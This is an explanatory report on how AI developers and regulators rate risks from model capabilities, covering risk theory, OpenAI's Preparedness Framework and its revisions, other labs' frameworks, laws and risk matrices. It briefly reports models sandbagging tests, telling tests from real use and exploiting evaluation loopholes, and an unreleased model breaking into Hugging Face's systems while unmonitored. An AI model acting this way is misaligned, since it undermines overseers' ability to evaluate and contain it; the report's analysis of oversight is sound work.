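# Qualitative and Quantitative Methods for Rating Risks from AI Capabilities

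## Capability, risk and the three kinds of rating scale

AI developers, governments and researchers rate how dangerous an AI model's abilities are. They assess, for example, how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, or how much damage it could do when it acts without supervision. Most give the result as a word or colour on an ordered scale, such as low, medium, high or critical. Fewer estimate probabilities and amounts of harm. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs.

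Suppose two teams assess the same model's skill at cyberattacks. One team rates it "High". The other reports that releasing the model would raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion from 2% to 3% (the figures are invented). A reader has to look up the first team's definition to find out what "High" means, and that definition is also verbal. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition, which applies "High" to capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm".

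The percentages could be badly wrong, but they refer to a definite event, period and size of change, so a reader can compare them with other risks and, over enough years, with the record of attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that it is much harder to falsify a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" than a prediction of a tenfold rise. Percentages also take more work to produce. A team can arrive at "High" from test results and judgement, but for percentages it also needs estimates of how many attackers there are, what they attack and how often they succeed.

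### Capability, hazard, harm and risk

A capability is something an AI model can do and how well it can do it. Harm is damage, such as deaths, injuries or lost money. Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an advanced AI system is safe, gives both definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "hazard" slightly more broadly, to include events and activities.

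Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write this as risk = hazard / safeguards to show that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a model that helps scientists develop medicines but might also help terrorists develop toxins. The amount of harm depends on the model's capability, how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than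 as risks themselves. Two models with identical abilities can carry different risks if one has strict access controls and anyone can download the other.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk R is the whole set of triplets:

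R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives an example of a triplet: a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01%, causing $100,000 of damage and two injuries. A footnote in the 1981 paper defines a hazard as the same list without the probabilities. Much writing about dangerous AI describes hazards in this sense. For example, the developer's text that uses the level "High" also warns that a model able to spread the means of creating a new biological threat "could cause millions of deaths". This warning gives a scenario and a consequence, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that the text attaches no numerical probability to any of its specific risks.

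When the consequences share a unit, an analyst can collapse the set into one figure, the expected harm, by multiplying each probability by its harm and adding up the products:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Take two invented scenarios for cyberattacks:

- an attack on a hospital group: 10% a year × $50 million = $5 million a year
- an attack that blacks out a region: 0.01% a year × $50 billion = $5 million a year

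The expected harm is $10 million a year. If releasing an AI model doubled the probability of the blackout to 0.02%, the total would rise to $15 million, and the extra $5 million would be the model's contribution. Each figure should include its time period, since 10% a year and 10% a decade are very different risks.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading. In the example, the two attacks contribute equally to the total, but hospitals and insurers can absorb a $50 million loss every ten years or so, while a $50 billion blackout would be much harder to absorb. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole curve, which gives the probability of losing at least any given amount. If only one of the attacks can happen in a given year, the probability of losing $50 million or more is 10.01%, and the probability of losing $50 billion is 0.01%. Expected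 harm is still useful for comparing options, but it doesn't show how much of the total comes from rare disasters.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US nuclear regulator's 1975 estimate of the risk of reactor accidents, objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding a residual category, "other", with its own probability. They also noted that the lists for the alternatives to building reactors are incomplete too, so one cannot choose between the options on that basis alone. The objection is stronger for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that nuclear and aerospace engineers can often specify and bound the ways a system can fail, but that nobody can do this for general-purpose models working in open-ended settings.

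Catastrophes involving AI also lack a long record from which to count frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. They define probability by comparison with a lottery. Someone who gives an event a probability of 3% is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing one of 30 chosen coupons from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probabilities, since they express how little the analyst knows, though they may still be inaccurate.

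### Words, scores and numbers

The standard vocabulary for ratings comes from information security. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012 for federal computer systems, classifies assessments as qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative.

A qualitative rating is a category without a number, such as "moderate" or "very high". A quantitative estimate uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment. For example, a probability of 2% a year means the same to an insurer as to an AI developer, and 4% is twice as much. A semi-quantitative rating uses bins or scores that have meaning only within their own scheme. NIST gives the example of a scale from 0 to 100 with five bins, which puts 70 and 71 in different bins, though the difference hardly matters, and 36 and 70 in the same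 bin, though that difference does matter. "Semi-quantitative" is also commonly used for ranges of real quantities, such as 1–5% or 10,000–100,000 deaths, which is how Koessler and colleagues use it.

Each kind of scale has drawbacks. Qualitative ratings are easy to communicate to decision-makers, but a scale with few levels makes it hard to rank the risks within a level. NIST also warns that experts may reach very different ratings unless each level has a clear definition or illustrative examples. Quantitative ratings suit cost-benefit analysis, but they take more expert time and lose much of their rigour when subjective judgements are hidden in them.

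The type of scale determines which calculations a rater may make with its ratings. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information the scale carries. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, records only order, so any renumbering that preserves the order is equally valid. Low, medium, high and critical can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 2, 10 and 500.

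Suppose one model rates low for biology and critical for cyberattacks, while another rates high for both. Under the numbering from 1 to 4, their averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second model looks more dangerous. Under the other numbering, the averages are 250.5 and 10, so the order reverses even though the ratings are the same. The averages depend on the distances between levels, which an ordinal scale does not specify.

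Amounts of money, numbers of deaths and yearly frequencies lie on ratio scales, which have equal units and a true zero. Converting between units, such as from dollars to cents, only multiplies the values by a constant, so "twice as much" stays true in any unit. Temperature in Celsius lies on what Stevens called an interval scale, which has equal steps but a zero set by convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, and both need a true zero, so no one can compute it from "likely" and "severe" without first replacing the words with quantities.

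Stevens conceded that averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results and that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complaining that people who apply his classification ignore long-standing criticisms of it. The steps in danger ratings, though, could be very unequal. A move from "high" to "critical" might double the expected harm or multiply it by a thousand, and the labels fit either case.

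### What capability tests measure

Most evidence about capabilities comes from three kinds of test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them based on practice among its member AI developers. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks that is quick to run and allows comparison between models. Some benchmarks ask about biology that a weapon-maker might need; others are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model attacks a computer system that the testers have prepared. In red-teaming, experts play the part of attackers or try to misuse the model. A controlled trial of human uplift gives one group of participants access to the model and withholds it from another. The uplift is the difference in how often the two groups complete a task.

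Trials take the most time and money and come closest to measuring risk, but they measure only one of several factors. If 10% of novices in a trial complete a laboratory procedure unaided and 20% complete it with the model's help, the model has doubled the chance of success, under test conditions, for a person who tries. To get from this result to a risk, an analyst still needs to know how many people would try in a year, whether they could obtain the materials, whether the police would stop them and how many people an attack would kill. Murray and colleagues multiply three quantities to estimate risk: how often someone sets a chain of events in motion, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm that results. The same doubling adds far more risk if hundreds of people try every year than if one person tries each century. Touzet and colleagues therefore call capability scores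 "input parameters to a risk model, not the output".

Benchmark scores are indirect evidence of potential harm. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capture-the-flag exercises cover only some aspects of real cyberattacks, and that benchmarks don't account for outside obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials. A score also understates a model's capability if the model refuses to answer, if testers prompt it badly, or if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. If the test questions were already in the training data, the score is too high. Better tools can improve a model's performance months after its release.

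*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a finding may well justify caution, but it does not estimate the probability of an attack.

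### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it, for example the ability to guide a person with basic technical training through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is an amount of risk, measured by probability and harm, above which an activity is unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that capability thresholds are the most common approach in AI developers' safety frameworks. The names can be misleading. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for levels of capability.

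Other industries provide the precedents for AI risk thresholds. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues describe an equivalent for AI that would limit how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

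Their main argument for such limits is that a risk threshold refers directly to harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may target an ability that turns out to be harmless. They also expect risk thresholds to help companies use safety resources more consistently. Deaths or dollars can serve as a common unit for biological and cyber risks, while capability thresholds set without risk thresholds may tolerate more danger in one field than in another. They concede that companies could be just as consistent without a limit if they acted on risk estimates. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. However, estimates of AI risk are unreliable, a company under a numerical limit has a motive to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how much harm to accept for the benefits.

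Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should first define risk thresholds, then use risk models, which describe how harm comes about, to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed those thresholds. They recommend relying mainly on the resulting capability thresholds for decisions. This plan depends on the link between capability and risk, and there is no agreed standard for modelling it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

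## How AI companies assign levels such as High and Critical, and why they use them

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first set a limit on risk and then derive capability thresholds from it, but most companies write the thresholds directly. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide whether a model's capabilities are High, Critical or neither. The framework covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Staff start with a scenario in which many people are harmed and end with a set of required safeguards. They consider how likely the harm is, but they don't have to give a probability.

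### From a threat scenario to a level

OpenAI first decides which abilities to rate. An ability qualifies only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Tests must be able to track the ability, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. In biology, the High level is based on a scenario in which terrorists without state backing attack with a known type of biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI fears a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of such attacks, but gives no figure for the present frequency or the increase.

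The company then describes an ability that would make the scenario more likely. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore reach High even if it adds nothing to what rival models already offer. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) places in its most serious class, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without a human.

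Testers cannot watch novices build weapons, so they test the model on related tasks instead. OpenAI's automated tests follow five stages in making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some consist of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work, and others test whether the model can use tools, for example to order precursor materials online. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. OpenAI prioritizes the biological tests and also uses them as indicators for chemical weapons.

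The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software they have, since a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI plans to find a test method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound.

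OpenAI decides the level by what it calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not by the scores alone. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report with anything that affects their interpretation, such as doubts about a test's method. If the evidence is thin, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may include attacks by expert red-teamers, laboratory studies or an evaluation by an outside organisation. The company gives no formula for weighing, say, a high benchmark score against a laboratory study in which novices failed.

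The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It may also seek opinions from independent experts. Its findings are recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the assessments in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

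The level determines which safeguards a model needs. If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI must protect its weights, the files that would let a thief run it, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before release. These might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users or limiting access to people the company trusts. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could still occur, the measures against each, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. The 2025 text does not specify adequate safeguards for this level, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

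The decision depends heavily on the words "sufficiently minimize". An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI does not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Judged on the text alone, the objection is fair, because two groups with the same Safeguards Report could reach opposite decisions and both say they had followed the procedure.

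A model can be assigned a level without having shown the ability in question. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Some of its tests can help to exclude a level but cannot establish that a model has reached it. This is a sensible policy for choosing safeguards, since unnecessary protection usually does less harm than missing protection. However, someone who sees only the word "High" cannot tell whether the ability was demonstrated or only suspected, and the two cases could differ widely in risk.

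### OpenAI's levels from 2023 to 2026

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI scored each model twice in every field, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release a model only if its scores with safeguards were medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if those scores were high or lower.

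In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. High and Critical now described only what a model can do, and the company assessed safeguards separately. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. It made nuclear and radiological threats a subject for research without levels, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It split autonomy into several parts and kept levels only for self-improvement.

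OpenAI has changed the test that safeguards must pass before it releases a model with high abilities. Safeguards used to have to bring the model's risk score down to medium, a level with a written definition. Now the Safety Advisory Group has to judge that the risk remaining with safeguards is small enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The change is smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the score with safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with high abilities if its safeguards brought that score down to medium.

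Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The 2025 text allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The safeguards required at a given level can therefore depend on what competitors do.

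The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses numbered tiers. In biology, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the descriptions of High and Critical almost word for word, while Tier 1 covers roughly the ground of the old "low" and "medium". The main descriptions compare as follows:

| What the model can do in biology | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 legal document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps no more than a textbook or search engine | Low | no level | Tier 1 |
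| Gives experts some extra help | Medium | no level | Tier 1 |
| Enables novices to create a known threat | High | High | Tier 2 |
| Enables experts to create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without a human | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |

OpenAI writes in the same document that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but it publishes no probabilities there. It says it makes these estimates, where practicable, "using risk tiers" that describe what a model might do or help someone do. The tiers therefore serve as the estimate of risk, although they describe capabilities.

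Two events in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to plan another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

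The Hugging Face break-in shows what can go wrong when safeguards depend on an assessment of a model's capabilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The harm also occurred during internal testing, whereas most of the safeguards tied to High are required only by the time a model is released. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools.

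The 2025 levels stayed in use in the meantime, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model under them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify them. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. A safety case could contain a probability, but it doesn't have to. In the 28 September guidelines, OpenAI doubts that such cases can be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

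### Levels at other developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies share several elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, and safeguards at release. The companies word their thresholds differently and attach their labels to different things.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses levels to describe a model's safeguards, so they indicate only indirectly how dangerous the model is. Its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy defines AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3, as sets of security and deployment measures. A model that reaches a capability threshold, such as the one for helping to make biological weapons, needs the next set of measures. If Anthropic could not provide them, the 2025 policy committed the company to pausing development until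 it could.

Google DeepMind sets its Critical Capability Levels by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and working out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Once a model reaches one of these levels, an internal governance body must accept a safety case before general release. Each level applies to a particular danger, so there is no common scale from low to critical for rating a model as a whole.

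The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow line serves as an early warning, and a red line marks unacceptable danger. Developers may deploy a model in the green zone routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone they should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory first applied the framework, it placed no model in the red zone. It placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, and it could not rule out that most belonged there for biology and chemistry too. A yellow rating, like OpenAI's High, can therefore mean either that evaluators found a model had reached the threshold or that they could not rule it out.

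### Why companies prefer levels

The strongest reason for using levels is the lack of data. There have been few serious incidents from which to estimate frequencies, and OpenAI's criteria make the shortage worse because a "net new" harm is by definition one that earlier tools could not have caused. OpenAI notes that past deployments are informative about existing risks, but that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a similar point made by the Frontier Model Forum in 2024 about "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". But a company can describe a dangerous ability and test for it before anyone has misused it.

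This is a good argument against relying on observed frequencies, but a weaker one against probabilities in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, which do not require a record of past events. The companies' case then depends on whether those probabilities could be estimated well enough to act on.

Levels are also quicker to apply and take less work. OpenAI releases models more often than it used to, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that models sometimes improve without a major new training run. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, but a full risk estimate would also need figures about attackers, which the tests do not provide. With levels, a company does most of the thinking about risk once, when it writes the threshold, and then only compares each new model with the description. However, a company could also save work by reusing a threshold derived from a numerical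 limit, the kind Koessler and colleagues propose.

Managers and the public can understand a level without training in statistics, an advantage NIST also recognises. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, while tests were still running, and could refer to a published definition of Critical. Calculating the probability of a costly cyberattack would have taken longer and required the company to explain many more assumptions.

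Staff can also act directly on a level. OpenAI describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments", and it dropped "low" and "medium" because they triggered no action. A probability of 2% is not enough to decide whether to release a model until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have decided this and published their limits. AI companies that use levels also decide how much risk is acceptable when they choose which abilities trigger safeguards and when they accept the risk that remains, but they do not have to state the amount.

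Finally, a number can look more certain than it is, especially when it hides the kind of subjective judgement NIST warns about. A figure of 3% may rest on one expert's guess about how many terrorist groups would try to use a model, and readers may quote the figure without mentioning the guess. An analyst can publish a range instead, such as 0.1% to 10%. This is more honest, but if the acceptable limit lies inside the range, someone still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

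Levels also benefit companies because the commitments attached to them can be vague, which, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, leaves companies free to decide later. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. This may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, as the paper acknowledges, but it makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to show that it has broken a commitment.

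### What the law accepts

Lawmakers have mostly left companies free to continue in this way. Measure 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, and companies may express it as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The measure's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical" and a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. A company can therefore meet the requirement to estimate probability without using a number, as OpenAI does in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to show compliance with the Code.

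California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers catastrophic risks, in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Its only requirement on likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". New York's legislature set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed the law that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's. Neither state specifies how probable such a disaster must be before a company has to act.

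These severity thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's own. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that killed 60 people would count under California's law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The threshold for "severe harm" can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred between them, which readers can see only because both definitions include numbers.

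California requires companies to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Vague levels add to the problem, because a prosecutor would have to show that a company's holistic judgement was wrong under the company's own definition. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares state and international laws in *Toward a Federal Framework* and finds that they share a baseline of published frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation. The report describes risk assessment as identifying potentially dangerous capabilities, which is close to what the companies already do.

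*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have government bodies define the levels instead of the companies. It argues that AI has no common hazard scale, whereas nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and several security and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI within six months and test them against real incidents. They would model the levels on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners would check the safeguards.

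A shared scale would allow comparisons between companies, which is now difficult because each writes its own definitions. The scale alone would not measure how likely harm is, because a hazard category indicates only how much protection something needs given what it could do. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and a liner, but crossing it in the rowboat is riskier.

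### How outsiders have judged the frameworks

The December 2025 study cited above is the most detailed assessment of company frameworks. Six researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

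A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so companies could improve by using practices that already exist. These would help less with the analysis and evaluation of risk, where combining the best practices would yield only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

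All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are prepared to accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers would give credit for qualitative conditions that someone could check, so the low scores are not simply a penalty for using words instead of numbers. But their ideal is a tolerance stated as probability and severity, and a framework built on capability levels will do badly by that standard. Some of the researchers also develop quantitative risk models, including Malcolm Murray, the lead author of the methodology discussed earlier. The scores may still be right, but they reflect the researchers' prior view of how companies ought to rate risk.

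The study also has limits, which it acknowledges. It scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and it scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Some of the scoring was subjective. A company that makes careful estimates in private but publishes only levels would receive a low score.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a sharper criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay series in which authors speak only for themselves. They reviewed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none "make provisions for putting probabilities on anything". They want frameworks to require a process that produces well-calibrated risk estimates, before and after safeguards, and that covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. The frameworks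 need not contain the estimates themselves, which would soon be out of date. In their view, a company should be able to give the chance that it will fail to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability.

Collman and colleagues mainly argue that identifying risks is different from estimating total risk. A company can list the scenarios it foresees, set a threshold for each and guard against all of them, yet still face a large risk from scenarios it did not list. Those scenarios get no level, which readers may mistake for safety. An estimate of total risk would need an "other" entry to cover them, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed for nuclear reactors. Collman and colleagues also object that companies write as if a test result were the same as a capability, when a model that stays below a threshold in tests may be able to do more.

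Some of this criticism is out of date because it addresses OpenAI's 2023 version. In the 2025 version, OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound and plans for models that deliberately underperform. The central complaint still applies to the published documents, because OpenAI later said that it estimates probabilities but did not include any. Collman and colleagues respond to the objection that the numbers would be wrong by arguing that this is part of the reason to publish them, because others can then criticise the estimates and the company can revise them. They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure together with the thresholds at which it would halt.

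They also suspect that companies avoid making an honest estimate because it would show that the risk is unacceptable. They believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding, and readers who doubt this will be less inclined to share the suspicion. But the demand for estimates does not depend on this suspicion. A company that thinks its risks are small could publish figures to support that belief, which would give critics something definite to dispute.

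## The risk matrix and its arithmetic

The levels that AI companies assign, such as High and Critical, rate a model's capability on a single scale. A risk matrix, or heatmap, uses two scales, one for how likely an event is and one for how severe it would be. A rater picks a category on each, and the cell where they meet gives the rating, usually as a colour. Hospitals, armies and oil companies use risk matrices, and Bengio and colleagues report that some AI developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks.

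### Building a matrix

Suppose an analyst wants to rate events in which an AI model contributes to economic damage. The analyst divides yearly probability into three bands, with limits at 1% and 10%, and damage into three bands, with limits at $10 million and $1 billion. This gives nine cells, which the analyst colours in the usual way:

| Probability per year | Under $10 million | $10 million to $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
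|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | yellow | red | red |
| 1% to 10% | green | yellow | red |
| Under 1% | green | green | yellow |

Managers use the colours in a risk matrix to decide how to respond to each risk. According to *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014), a review of practice in the oil and gas industry, green means the risk is acceptable, yellow means the company should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and red means the company must act. The analyst estimates the probability and damage of each event and places it in the matching cell. A cyberattack with a 5% probability and $200 million in damage goes in the centre cell, which is yellow.

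The bands here are invented, but a real analyst would have little more basis for choosing them. Thomas and colleagues note that there is no scientific method for choosing the bands, so many practitioners copy them from company documents. Other matrices have only words on their axes, and different people can rate the same hazard very differently on them.

### Reversed rankings and compressed ranges

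Compare two risks on this matrix:

- Risk A: 0.9% a year × $50 billion = $450 million a year, yellow
- Risk B: 11% a year × $12 million = $1.32 million a year, red

Risk A has about 340 times the expected harm of Risk B, but a company that deals with red risks first would start with B. Analysts call this a rank reversal. It happens here because B is just above the lower limits of its probability and damage bands, while A is just below the upper limit of its probability band and far into a damage band that has no upper limit.

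One could object that expected harm is the wrong measure. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that a risk also depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, which neither axis measures. Wall reports that the loss people feel often grows more slowly than the amount lost, in proportion to that amount raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. Even at 0.5, which shrinks large losses the most, Risk A would be about five times as bad as Risk B. For a decision-maker whose fear of ruinous losses grows faster than their size, Risk A would be more than 340 times as bad.

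Reversals also occur in official matrices. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through an example from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of the method. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the larger spill is rated "high" risk and the smaller one "medium". But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other leak.

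A matrix may also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The centre cell of the invented matrix includes both a 1% chance of losing $10 million, an expected harm of $100,000, and a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, an expected harm of $100 million. Both risks are rated yellow, although the second has a thousand times the expected harm of the first. Cox calls this range compression.

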